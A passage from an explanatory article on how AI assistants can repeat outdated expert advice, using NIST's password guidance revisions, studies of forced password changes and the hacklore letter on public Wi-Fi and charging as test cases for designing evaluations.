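# Do AI assistants repeat outdated expert advice? Security advice as a test case

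## How advice goes out of date and where an assistant's answers come from

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice. Expert advice changes over the years, but the older version usually stays online, often on far more pages than the new one. For example, researchers testing assistants on common security questions asked a 2024 model what makes a secure password. It recommended mixing character types (capitals, digits, symbols) and changing the password regularly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, had dropped both recommendations in 2017.

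One answer from 2024 is weak evidence about assistants in general, and weaker evidence about newer ones. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 270 security and privacy questions from real users to five models, leaving web search on for the commercial ones. They found GPT 5.5's responses "good enough" on 98% of the questions, compared with 47% for Llama 4, a model that anyone can download. The scores cover each answer as a whole, so they don't show how much of Llama 4's shortfall came from outdated advice and how much from ordinary gaps.

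### Outdated advice, myths and mistakes

Expert consensus means what most qualified people and the responsible bodies in a field recommend at a given date. The date matters because the same advice can match the consensus in one year and contradict it in another. A single dissenter doesn't change the consensus, even one who turns out to be right. *New Myths for Old* (2026), a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, is by someone who was already arguing against monthly password changes in 2006, eleven years before NIST advised against them.

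NIST's 2017 change was a revision, meaning a dated change in which a responsible body withdraws, reverses or narrows its own earlier recommendation. Outdated advice is advice that experts once gave and have since withdrawn. Expert opinion can also shift without a revision. Over the past decade, security experts have adopted two-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone) and come to see antivirus software as less important. A single date is hard to assign to such a gradual shift, and without one a tester has a much weaker case for marking an answer as outdated.

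Folklore is advice that circulates by repetition, whether or not experts ever supported it. The CERIAS post puts password changes in this category. It says that the idea had lasted about thirty years by 2006, and that people stop examining a claim once enough policy memos, audit checklists, advertisements and sales presentations have repeated it. Advice can be both folklore and outdated, because "folklore" describes how it spreads and "outdated" describes whether experts still support it. The post also calls the monthly change a "myth", which is fair given the evidence but obscures the fact that a standards body once endorsed it.

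Here, a myth is a claim that experts never endorsed, such as the claim that a browser's private mode hides a person's activity from their employer. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023), Kim and colleagues tested models on common misconceptions and reported that the models endorsed them in a non-negligible share of cases. A good result on such a test would not show that a model avoids outdated advice. Experts who write about a myth argue against it from the start, but official documents recommended password changes until the year they were revised, so a model learning from expert text would have learned the old rule from the best sources available.

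A plain factual error is different again, because no expert ever held it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on text from 2022 and asked who leads a company in 2025. The model may name the former chief executive, or it may invent someone. The paper distinguishes these wrong answers by checking them against a dated list of everyone who has held the post, where only the former chief executive appears. It cautions that an answer that matches no one on the list may be invented, or the list may be incomplete. The same caution applies to advice.

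A model's confidence does not help identify outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether several existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error in a model could identify facts that had changed after its training ended. Across six models, the methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

### From training text to answer

An assistant runs on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how training sets these numbers. The model gets a piece of text with the next word missing, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned", and guesses the word. Its early guesses are close to random. Training then adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better guess more likely, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web.

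According to OpenAI, the finished model keeps no copies of its training text, so an engineer can't fix outdated password advice by finding and replacing a stored page. Training on each page about passwords, old or new, has slightly changed the same set of numbers. The pages come from many different years, and as Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Set the Clock*, training generally doesn't tell the model which year a page is from. For example, a model may be trained on a 2005 security handbook and its 2020 replacement without being told which is newer.

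A model can give different answers to the same question because a sentence usually has several plausible continuations, and the choice among them is partly random. Kim and colleagues asked each of their questions ten times, and even the commercial models sometimes gave contradictory answers between runs. Getting current advice about passwords once therefore shows that a model can give it, but not that it will do so consistently.

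A model's training text includes little or nothing written after a date called the training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of these cutoffs, reports that developers seldom make major updates to a finished model, partly because training it on new text can damage what it learned earlier. They release a new model instead. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of the company's latest models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026.

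A model's knowledge doesn't stop sharply at its cutoff date. Anthropic defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", which leaves room for patchy knowledge before and after it. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes that knowledge as solid on common topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find it. *LLMLagBench* reports that models may give a date that is too early and also invent details about events long after their training ended.

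After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training that shapes how it answers. OpenAI describes this stage as aligning the model to human preferences. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* says the training uses demonstrations, in which people show the model a good response, and comparisons, in which they choose the better of two responses. This stage could make outdated advice either less or more likely. A rater who knows about the 2017 revision would mark down an answer that recommends regular password changes, but one who has followed that rule at work for twenty years might find the same answer reassuringly thorough.

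The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, can also affect the answer. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to answer as a well-informed person in June 2026 would, to point out where its knowledge could be superseded, and to direct the user to web search. It also corrects one piece of outdated advice by telling the model to recommend a particular eating-disorder helpline because another has permanently closed. Such a correction works for a telephone number, but nobody could write one for every recommendation that experts have withdrawn. A warning about events since June 2026 also doesn't help with advice that went out of date in 2017.

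The other source is web search, which users of Claude can switch on or off. A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. With search on, the assistant can use a page published that morning, but it can also use an old one that is still online. Even if it finds the right page, it may still give the wrong answer. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), which found that all eight models tested had memorised outdated medical information, notes that models can reject newer text and fall back on what they learned in training.

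### Four explanations for an old answer

When an assistant tells someone to change their password every ninety days, the advice could have at least four different causes, and it would look the same in each case.

The simplest explanation for an outdated answer is that the model's training text didn't include the revision. Elbadry and colleagues illustrate this with a football team that had one coach until 2020, a second until 2023 and a third since then. Suppose a model asked in 2026 who coaches the team names the second coach. If its training cutoff was in 2022, that was the latest answer its training text could have contained, but if the cutoff was in 2024, the change had already happened and something else must explain the answer. By the same reasoning, a missing revision is a poor explanation for old password advice from any current model, because its training text runs about nine years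 past NIST's change. It is a much better explanation for outdated advice on a medical guideline revised last month. It may also explain why a model misses an obscure revision from before its cutoff, if few pages mentioned it.

Another possibility is that the training text did include the revision, but the old version outweighed it. Pages had recommended regular password changes for decades before any withdrew the recommendation. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this when they used Wikipedia tables to build questions whose answers change often. Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 better than those of any other year. In medicine, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that accuracy was gradually lower for more recent current guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff.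 They suggest that people cite older guidelines more, so models learn them more firmly.

That is a plausible reading, but they did not test it directly, and one of their own results doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply learn older advice more strongly. When they asked for the recommendation from a specific earlier year, the models were only between a quarter and a little over half as accurate as they were on the current one. Evidently, a model can repeat old guidance without being asked for it even if it recalls that guidance poorly on request.

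A model may also give the old answer because it has learned the revision but doesn't apply it. Such a model answers no to "Does NIST still recommend regular password changes?" but includes regular changes in its tips when asked "How do I keep my account safe?" Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that models can fail to use newer knowledge they already have. They further trained Llama 2 on undated questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly for the target year, and its score against the answers of 2022 rose by up to 62%. Because they chose questions the model could already sometimes answer, much of the gain probably came from drawing out newer facts it had already learned.

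An assistant can fail to apply revised advice even when it is given the new text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an earlier medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and fully applied it in its recommendation in 77.9%. In the small model studied most closely, only 5.9% of responses kept outdated content, and many of the other failures were omissions, such as leaving out a condition on who should get the treatment, so the gap between recognising and applying a revision should not be attributed entirely to old advice surviving.

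Finally, experts may disagree. One organisation may have withdrawn a recommendation that another keeps, or an organisation may have withdrawn it for one group of people but kept it for everyone else. An answer that follows the experts who still recommend the practice may be incomplete, but it isn't outdated. Test designers can avoid this difficulty by pairing each guideline only with earlier ones from the same organisation on the same topic, as Guan and colleagues did. This makes it clear which guideline replaced which and excludes disagreements between organisations.

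More than one of these can be true at once. An assistant might fail to apply a revision, for instance, because the old version is repeated so often. These possibilities still need separate treatment because each calls for a different test and remedy. Retraining a model to favour the newest guidance, for example, would do harm where that guidance is one side of an unresolved dispute.

| What lies behind the old answer | A test that would point to it | A remedy that fits |
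|---|---|---|
| The training text lacked the revision | Compare the revision's date with the training cutoff, then ask about the revision directly with search off | Search, a supplied document or a newer model |
| The old version outweighs the new one | With search off, ask many times and compare topics that have more or less old text behind them | More weight on current guidance in training, or the new guidance supplied with the question |
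| The model has learned the revision but does not apply it | In separate conversations, ask for advice and then ask whether that advice has changed | A question that asks for current guidance, better standing instructions, or further training in how to answer |
| Experts disagree | Check what each responsible body recommends today, and to whom | An answer that sets out the disagreement |

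## Recording what experts said and when they changed it

To work out why an assistant gave an old answer, a tester has to know what the advice used to be, what replaced it and when. A revision record is a table of these facts, with one row for each piece of advice. Each row gives the old and new wording, the date of the change, the organization that issued the advice and the people it is meant for.

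The wording of the old advice causes the most trouble, because people tend to fill it in from memory or from a news report. A tester should open the official documents instead. For example, NIST's guidance on regular password changes in the 2000s was much milder than later accounts suggest.

### What NIST published about passwords

NIST's rules for logins are in Special Publication 800-63. Burr, Dodson and Polk (2004) wrote the early edition, *Electronic Authentication Guideline*. NIST published it in June 2004 and corrected it that September, and Burr and colleagues updated it in April 2006.

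They measured a password's strength in bits of entropy, an estimate of how hard it is to guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. An eight-character password that someone chose freely scored 18 bits. It gained 6 bits if the system required capitals and non-alphabetic characters, and another 6 if it rejected common words and passwords.

NIST expected people to satisfy the character rule in the most predictable way, with a capital at the start and punctuation at the end, and called the rule's benefit "probably modest". It also admitted that it had little data on the passwords people actually choose.

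The guideline covered regular password changes in a separate calculation. At the second of its four security levels, an attacker guessing at a login page could have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of success over the life of the password. For a 30-bit password, that allows about 65,000 wrong guesses. In one worked example, a system locks an account for 24 hours after six failures and requires a new password every two years. The attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses before the password changes, well under the limit.

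The two-year change hardly matters in that example, because an attacker making six guesses a day would need about thirty years to use up the allowance. But if the system drops the character rule, the password falls to 24 bits, the allowance shrinks to 1,024 guesses, and the attacker reaches it in under six months. So a system with weaker passwords had to replace them sooner. That is a reason for some systems to make passwords expire, but it doesn't support telling everyone to change their password every ninety days. The guideline's requirements for password logins set no interval, and another of its examples uses ten years.

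Later accounts left out this detail. *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, says the earlier NIST guidelines advocated strict complexity rules and regular password resets. That description doesn't fit this document, though it may fit another NIST publication that deals with passwords. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) told NIST that many security professionals still thought it recommended expiry, "as in the 2000s".

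A tester looking for stronger old wording might find NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (2009). NIST posted it for public comment in April 2009 and retired it in April 2016 without finalizing it, so nothing in it counts as a NIST recommendation. Microsoft is a clearer example of a reversal. Its baseline settings for Windows included password expiry until 2019, when the company removed it and, as Sullivan (2019) reported, called it "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value".

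NIST first advised against regular password changes in June 2017. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) stated that organisations "SHOULD NOT" require people to change passwords "arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)" and "SHOULD NOT" require a mixture of character types. The guidelines did require organisations to set a minimum of eight characters for passwords people chose themselves, and to force a change if there was evidence that a password had been compromised.

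NIST prints these verbs in capitals because it gives them fixed meanings. "SHALL NOT" is a prohibition, and an organisation that ignores it does not conform to the guideline. "SHOULD NOT" discourages a practice without prohibiting it. So from 2017 to 2025, an organisation could make its staff change their passwords every ninety days and still conform.

The title page of the 2017 edition mentions updates from March 2020, which could lead a tester to record the wrong year. The document's table of corrections lists no changes to the password section, so the right date for the "SHOULD NOT" is June 2017.

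The fourth revision of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) turned the advice into a prohibition. Organisations "SHALL NOT" require periodic password changes or mixtures of character types, though they must still force a change after a compromise. The revision has three possible dates. NIST's editorial board approved it on May 30, 2025, the cover is dated July, and NIST (2025) announced its release on August 1. The release date is the most useful for testing assistants, because no model could have learned the final text before NIST published it.

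A model could, however, have learned NIST's rule on password length from a draft. The draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* released on August 21, 2024, said organisations had to require at least eight characters and "SHOULD" require 15. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted this rule with approval in *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*. The final version requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only thing protecting the account, and allows a minimum of eight when the login also needs a second factor. An assistant that gives NIST's rule as "eight required, fifteen recommended" is probably repeating the draft.

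| | Burr and colleagues (2004, updated 2006) | Grassi and colleagues (June 2017) | Temoshok and colleagues (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular changes | No set interval; used in examples to limit guessing | SHOULD NOT require | SHALL NOT require |
| Mixed character types | Worth 6 bits of strength, but optional | SHOULD NOT require | SHALL NOT require |
| Minimum length | No single figure | 8, if the user chooses the password | 15, or 8 with a second factor |

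The later editions also dropped the old reasoning for requiring a mix of character types. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the fourth revision, cites analyses of stolen password databases that showed less benefit from these rules than experts had first thought. Someone who would have chosen "password" tends to pick "Password1" when a capital and a number are required, and "Password1!" when a symbol is required too. Burr and colleagues had predicted much the same in 2004, but they had no large collection of real passwords to check it against.

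### Experiments on forced password changes

The usual argument for regular password changes is that a forced change should lock out a thief who has someone's password without the owner knowing. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large study of how well this works.

The researchers obtained the password histories of 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their main login password every three months. Each history held 4 to 15 passwords used between 2004 and 2009, stored in scrambled form as hashes. They recovered 31,075 of the 51,141 passwords with cracking tools, then kept only the 7,752 accounts in which they had recovered at least one password that the owner later replaced.

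For each account, they took an old password and tried to guess a randomly chosen later one by making small edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2" or moving the digits in "$steve27" to the front. They chose which edits to try first based on what people had done in four-fifths of the accounts, then tested that order on the remaining fifth.

The best set of edits found the new password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. That speed assumes an attacker who can make unlimited guesses, for instance against a stolen file that the new password unlocks. A login page that locks after a few failures is much harder to attack, but even there, five guesses were enough to find 13% of the new passwords, and ten were enough to find 18%. The paper's summary gives a figure of 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses, but 17% is the total share broken by a list of 50 simple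 edits, and the guess count is an average.

People who had edited an old password once were likely to do it again, and the attack succeeded 63% of the time on accounts with that history. Stronger passwords did not consistently give more protection. The attack broke 54% of the accounts in the weakest fifth by password strength, 22% in the next fifth, and between 40% and 44% in each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who work hard on a good password don't want to repeat the effort every three months, but they didn't test this.

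The 41% probably overstates the problem for users as a whole, because the sample left out accounts whose passwords the researchers couldn't crack at all. But an attacker who knew more about the owner could try better edits. Forced changes did keep the attacker in the study out of the other 59% of accounts, though they worked far less well than their supporters had assumed.

The argument for dropping forced password changes therefore also depends on the harm they do, and the evidence for that is less direct. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting that frequent expiry leads people to write passwords down or choose very simple ones. They couldn't check whether it leads to simpler passwords, because every account in their data had been subject to forced changes, which left no comparison group. In one of the studies they cite, by Adams and Sasse, half of the 139 questionnaire respondents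 said they built their passwords around a common element. That supports the idea that people recycle passwords, but it relies on what respondents were willing to report.

NIST's reasons for the 2017 change match what Zhang and colleagues measured. NIST explains in its FAQ that regular password changes give a false sense of security, because attackers can try the same common edits to an old password that its owner would make. It adds that changes should be rare so that people are less tempted to pick a weak password they expect to replace soon.

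Other experts had reached similar conclusions by then. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviewed the research on frequent changes and questioned whether the rule protected accounts against real attacks. *Time for Password Expiration to Die* (2017), published by the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had also recommended ending password expiry. Two national bodies and a major software company withdrew their support for the rule within a few years, which is good evidence that expert consensus had changed.

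### Padlocks, text messages and other login advice

For years, public advice was to look for the padlock in the browser's address bar before typing in a card number. The padlock only ever meant the connection was encrypted, and a fraudster can set up an encrypted site as easily as a bank can. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon in September 2023.

A banner on NIST's website still says that a lock or "https://" means "you've safely connected to the .gov website". That is reasonable for .gov addresses, which belong to US government organisations, but a reader could easily apply it to every site with a lock. In the record, "the padlock means this site is honest" probably counts as a myth rather than outdated advice, unless a tester finds a responsible body that taught it and later withdrew it. Google's redesign shows when one browser removed the icon, but not that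 any such body withdrew the claim.

NIST has restricted login codes sent by text message but has not withdrawn them. Temoshok and colleagues still allow organisations to send codes over the telephone network, but those organisations must offer everyone an alternative and should look for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card, before sending a code. Grassi and colleagues had already attached extra requirements to these codes in 2017, so a tester shouldn't date the first restrictions to 2025. An assistant that recommends text codes as an improvement on a password alone is not giving outdated advice, but it would be wrong if it called them safe from phishing, in which a fake site tricks someone into handing over the code.

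A less famous change in the same document makes a better row because the same body allowed a specific practice and then withdrew it on a known date, for a stated reason. The 2017 edition allowed a login method in which a person compares a code on the phone with one on the computer and taps to confirm that they match. The 2025 edition withdrew it because people may approve the request without comparing the codes. Attackers had exploited this by sending repeated requests until the owner approved one to make the requests stop.

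Small changes of wording can also matter. In 2017, NIST defined a password as a secret that the user chooses and memorises, but its 2025 definition covers a secret that the user has "either memorized or recorded". NIST also used to recommend letting people paste passwords, which helps password managers work. It now requires organisations to allow password managers. An assistant that told users, without qualification, never to write down a password would now look dated, although NIST still warns in the appendix that some ways of recording passwords are unsafe.

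### Public Wi-Fi and public charging points

Advice on public Wi-Fi and public USB charging is harder to record, because the best-known attempt to retire the old warnings is a campaign letter. Bob Lord, a former security official at Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, launched it in November 2025 on hacklore.org, a site he runs as a personal project. According to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*, the signatories included executives from companies such as Okta and Microsoft, academics, and Jen Easterly, Lord's former boss at the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

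Lyons, in *Ex-CISA officials, CISOs dispel 'hacklore,' spread cybersecurity truths*, counted 86 signatories at the launch. Lord's *Launching the Hacklore Project!*, published in the Hacklore Newsletter on December 5, 2025, put the number at roughly 100. A record should include the date of any such count.

*An Open Letter* lists six pieces of advice to retire:

1. Avoid public Wi-Fi.
2. Never scan QR codes.
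3. Never charge devices from public USB ports.
4. Turn off Bluetooth and NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payment.
5. Regularly clear cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser.
6. Regularly change passwords.

On Wi-Fi, the signatories write that large-scale compromises are "exceedingly rare today", because modern products encrypt traffic even on open networks. They add that personal VPNs, which route a person's traffic through another company's computers, offer most people little extra benefit. On charging, they write that there are no verified cases of "juice jacking", in which someone uses a charging port to steal data or install malicious software. In place of the old advice, they recommend software updates, multi-factor authentication and a password manager.

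The Wi-Fi claim is about how common attacks are on a large scale, and a rare attack can still threaten a journalist or executive whom someone has chosen to target. In February 2026, The Hacklore Newsletter reported under the heading "Zombie Advice of the Month" that the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, still tells people never to log in to accounts on public Wi-Fi because somebody might be eavesdropping. Encryption is a good answer to that worry, since an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can't read a password, but it doesn't settle what a person facing a determined attacker should do.

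Low Entropy's blog post *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* raises a more detailed objection, about privacy. It accepts that the warnings about Wi-Fi, charging, Bluetooth and password changes are now "very bad advice" for almost everyone. It makes an exception for people whom an intelligence agency might target, and a smaller one for simple USB gadgets, which can be more vulnerable than phones. But it argues that the letter gives up too easily on tracking. A QR code usually sits in one physical place, so scanning it shows the website where the person is. If many restaurants use the same company for their menus, that company can build a log of where and when someone eats and how much they spend.

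The objection to the cookie advice is weaker. The blogger argues that clearing cookies can still reduce tracking, but agrees that it has no security benefit and uses private browsing windows instead. The letter is mostly about whether someone will break into an account or device, while the blogger is concerned with how much companies will learn about its owner. A tester who asks "Is it safe to scan QR codes?" would need to say whether "safe" refers to break-ins or tracking before marking an answer as outdated.

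Official bodies have themselves recently given the old advice on USB charging. In April 2023 the FBI told people to avoid free charging stations in airports, hotels and shopping centres. Schneier (2023), in *FBI Advising People to Avoid Public Charging Stations*, was "unconvinced" by the warning, but said he carried a data-blocking adaptor for stations that looked suspicious. The US Transportation Security Administration told travellers on March 5, 2025 not to plug phones directly into airport USB ports, according to Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking*.

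After the letter appeared, The Hacklore Newsletter relayed a report in *The Times* that the US Federal Communications Commission had taken down its page on juice jacking. The removal suggests that the agency's position is changing, but readers can't tell from it what the new advice is, or whether the agency now thinks the old advice was wrong.

The campaign's own position has hardened too. The letter claimed only that there were no verified cases of juice jacking, but by spring 2026 The Hacklore Newsletter was calling it "a crime that literally never happens". The evidence supports the letter's claim better. A lack of verified cases is a good reason to spend little effort on a threat, but it can't show that nobody has ever carried out the attack.

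### Who the advice is for, and what else is in force

NIST wrote its password rules for organisations that run logins. The rules are formally for the US federal government, though others may adopt them voluntarily. Organisations that follow them may not require users to change their passwords regularly. This restriction doesn't apply to users' own choices, so someone at home who changes a strong, unique password every January isn't breaking a NIST rule.

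It is still reasonable to extend NIST's advice for organisations to individual users. If regular password changes protected people well, NIST would have little reason to stop organisations from requiring them, and the hacklore letter gives the same advice directly to the public. But the record should show that this is an inference. Applying NIST's length rule to users is also an inference. Its 15 characters is a minimum that an organisation must enforce when it relies on passwords alone, so an assistant that suggests 14 characters to a user hasn't repeated a withdrawn rule.

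Other rules may still require a practice that experts have dropped. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the PCI DSS security standard. Version 4.0, published in 2022, requires passwords to be changed at least every 90 days if they are the only factor protecting an account on the systems it covers. A business is exempt if it continually analyses the security of its accounts and adjusts access automatically. If a shop's IT manager asks how often staff must change their passwords, the correct answer may therefore be "every 90 days", and an assistant that cites NIST and says "never" could put the shop in breach of the standard. A tester should check which version is in force when the test is run.

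Scoring has to distinguish reports of existing rules from advice. "Some employers and the payment-card standard still require regular changes" is correct, but "You should change your password every 90 days for security" is outdated advice when the person asking has mentioned no such rule. A scorer who only searches answers for mentions of regular password changes would mark both the same way. NIST's own text could cause a similar mistake, because it still recommends that services make people log in again at set intervals, such as every 30 days at the lowest security level. Logging in again uses the existing password and doesn't involve choosing a new one.

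The type of document also matters. Before NIST finished its fourth revision, it published drafts, took public comments and had an editorial board approve the text, and anyone can compare the result with the edition it replaced. An open letter shows only that its signatories agree with one another, because people who disagreed or never saw it aren't listed. The hacklore signatories have relevant experience, and Lord reports that many of them helped refine the recommendations, so the letter is useful evidence of where opinion is heading. Finding out what share of experts agree would take a survey, and only the FBI can withdraw its own advice.

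### A completed row

The row for regular password changes looks like this once these distinctions are in place.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Change passwords at regular intervals |
| Old wording | NIST, 2004: no set interval, but examples use changes every two or ten years to limit guessing. Microsoft, until 2019: expiry included in its Windows baseline settings |
| New wording | NIST, 2017: organisations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes. NIST, 2025: they "SHALL NOT" |
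| Date | June 2017 for the advice; August 1, 2025 for the prohibition |
| Issuing body | NIST, with Microsoft making the same change in 2019 |
| Whom it addresses | Organisations that run logins; its use as advice to the public is an inference |
| Exceptions | Change a password after a compromise; PCI DSS may require changes every 90 days |
| Outdated answer | Tells an ordinary user to change passwords on a schedule, with no sign of a compromise and no rule that requires it |

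A row should count towards an assistant's score only if it records a revision and no responsible body still gives the old advice to the same people. The row on regular password changes counts for questions from the general public, because PCI DSS addresses businesses. The row on the login method based on comparing codes counts for questions from organisations. The USB charging row doesn't count unless the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration have withdrawn their warnings by the time of the test. The rows on public Wi-Fi, QR codes and cookies don't count as long as the evidence that the advice changed depends on the letter.

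A tester can still ask about the items that fail, to learn whether an assistant explains the disagreement. Those answers should stay out of the outdated share, so that siding with the FBI doesn't affect an assistant's result.

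## Deciding which advice matters most

A revision record shows which advice is outdated, but not how much harm an assistant does by repeating it. Someone who clears their browser cookies every week on an assistant's advice loses a few minutes logging back in. Changing twenty passwords every three months takes far more time, and people who do it may feel they have done enough and never set up a password manager. A tester who counts each answer as one outdated tip would treat both tips as equally harmful.

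Following advice also takes time. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015), in *no one can hack my mind*, cite an estimate that one hour from every US user is worth $2.5 billion in total. They argue that experts should ask only for steps that are effective and realistic. To score an assistant on the same principle, a tester needs to know which steps experts prioritize.

### What experts put first, from 2014 to 2024

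In early 2014, Ion and colleagues surveyed 231 experts with at least five years' experience in computer security, and 294 non-experts. They asked both groups for the three most important things they did to stay safe online. They also asked the experts to rate 20 pieces of advice for a non-technical user on a five-point scale, taking into account how well the advice worked and how realistic it was.

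The two groups gave very different lists. Experts most often named software updates (35%), unique passwords (25%) and two-factor authentication (20%). Non-experts most often named antivirus software (42%) and strong passwords (31%), followed by regular password changes and visiting only known websites (21% each). Only 2% of experts named password changes, and this was three years before NIST advised against requiring them. Experts evidently didn't rely on the practice much, but may still have thought it mildly useful.

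Busse, Schäfer and Smith (*Replication*, 2019) repeated the study with 288 non-experts and 75 mostly European experts, and found the most common expert advice largely unchanged. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (*Replication*, 2025) repeated it in 2024 with 990 non-experts and 75 experts, and found a larger shift. They used the original rating question, which makes their ratings comparable with those from 2014.

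| Advice | Ion and colleagues (2014 data) | Ortloff and colleagues (2024 data) |
|---|---|---|
| Change passwords regularly | In the top three of 2% of experts; experts did not rate it | Experts did not rate it |
| Use a password manager | In the top three of 12% of experts; 48% called it very good advice | In the top three of 59%; 56% called it very good |
| Install updates | In the top three of 35% of experts; 72% called automatic updates very good | Fewer experts named updates; 61% called automatic updates very good |
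| Use two-factor authentication | In the top three of 20% of experts; 47% called it very good | More experts named it; 44% called it very good |

Experts' answers changed most on password managers. The share of experts who put password managers in their top three rose almost fivefold, while the tool's rating rose by only eight points, which could be chance in a sample of 75. Experts already thought well of password managers in 2014, and many more now treat one as essential to their own security. Since Busse and colleagues found little change in common expert advice by 2018, much of the shift probably came later.

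Fewer experts named updates in 2024 than in 2014, yet automatic updates had the highest average rating of all the advice in 2024. Ortloff and colleagues suggest that experts may now take updates for granted because devices install them automatically. But the share of experts who rated updating applications "very good" fell from 55% to 35%. Some of that drop may reflect differences between the two groups. Nearly half of the 2014 experts were American, while 92% of the 2024 group were European and many had less experience.

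Expert ratings of two-factor authentication hardly changed, but the share of non-experts using it for at least one account rose from 62% in 2014 to 93% in 2024. Experts were still more likely than non-experts to put it in their top three, by 18 percentage points in the first survey, 24 in the second and 19 in the third.

The surveys provide much less evidence about password changes. Ortloff and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 pieces of advice. One was to ask an AI such as ChatGPT for security advice, which 5% called very good. Regular password changes were not on the list, so the ratings can't show whether expert opinion on them changed after NIST's revision.

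Experts' own habits are also a poor guide to what they would tell other people. One expert told Ion and colleagues that they opened emails from strangers all the time, but "I tell my mother not to". In 2024, 80% of experts rated avoiding attachments from unknown senders as good advice, but only 11% said they followed it. Experts' ratings of advice are therefore a better basis for scoring an assistant than their own habits.

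Experts give a much longer list when asked for advice in their own words. Reeder, Ion and Consolvo reported 152 pieces of expert advice in their 2017 article *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online*. An assistant couldn't fit all 152 into one answer, but it could fit the six most common tips from a preliminary survey by the same team: keep software up to date, use unique passwords, use strong passwords, turn on two-factor authentication, run antivirus software and use a password manager.

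### 374 recommendations without an order

There is even more advice online. For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) had 50 people write search queries about security and collected the top 20 Google results for each query. They added pages from websites that security specialists, university IT staff and librarians recommended. The searches took place in September 2017, three months after NIST's revision.

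This produced 1,264 documents about online security, privacy or safety. Only 614 had advice for ordinary users, and the rest were advertisements or pages with nothing to act on. The 614 documents contained 374 different recommendations, which appeared 2,780 times in total.

The researchers then measured the quality of the advice in three ways, with the help of 1,586 users and 41 professional security experts:

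- **Whether people could follow it.** Three users rated each recommendation on how confident they would be of carrying it out, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be.
- **Whether people could understand it.** Readers filled in words missing from the documents, a standard comprehension exercise called a cloze test.
- **Whether it worked.** Three experts judged whether each recommendation would help a typical user, make no difference or do harm. They also estimated the change in risk and gave it a priority.

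Only 49 of the 374 recommendations received the worst possible rating on any of the four measures of how easy they were to follow, and experts considered 89% of the 374 effective. The documents rated less well for clarity, especially those on passwords and network security. But people follow only a small fraction of the advice they receive, and the researchers concluded that a lack of guidance on where to start was a larger problem than poor individual tips. Experts placed 118 recommendations among the top five things a user should do, and users placed 146 among their top three. The US government alone offered 205 different pieces of advice.

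The figure of 118 is good evidence that experts as a group have no agreed short list, but it doesn't show that individual experts are unable to choose. If 41 experts each chose only five recommendations, they could name as many as 205 between them. Each expert also rated about 38 recommendations on average, so most had no chance to compare an item with the other three hundred or so. Redmiles and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the priorities.

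Users' own priorities would not solve the problem, because they correlate little or not at all with experts' priorities. In the University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Users (Computed with Matrix Factorization)*, from the same project, "Buy devices with security-focused platforms" ties for first place, but experts rank it well below two-factor authentication and password managers.

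A tester who relies on experts to decide which advice matters most may also adopt their outdated views. In mid-2019, three experts assessed the advice not to change passwords unless they become compromised. All three called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would raise a user's risk by 30%. NIST had by then been giving organisations almost exactly that advice for two years. Three people can't represent a profession, but their answers show that this problem can occur.

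### Why old items stay on the list

For *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?* (2023), Neil, Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who write security advice for non-experts. Twelve were freelancers, six worked for universities and three worked in industry. Sixteen said they updated their advice after a new threat or incident became prominent, and 13 said incidents or current trends helped them decide what to put first.

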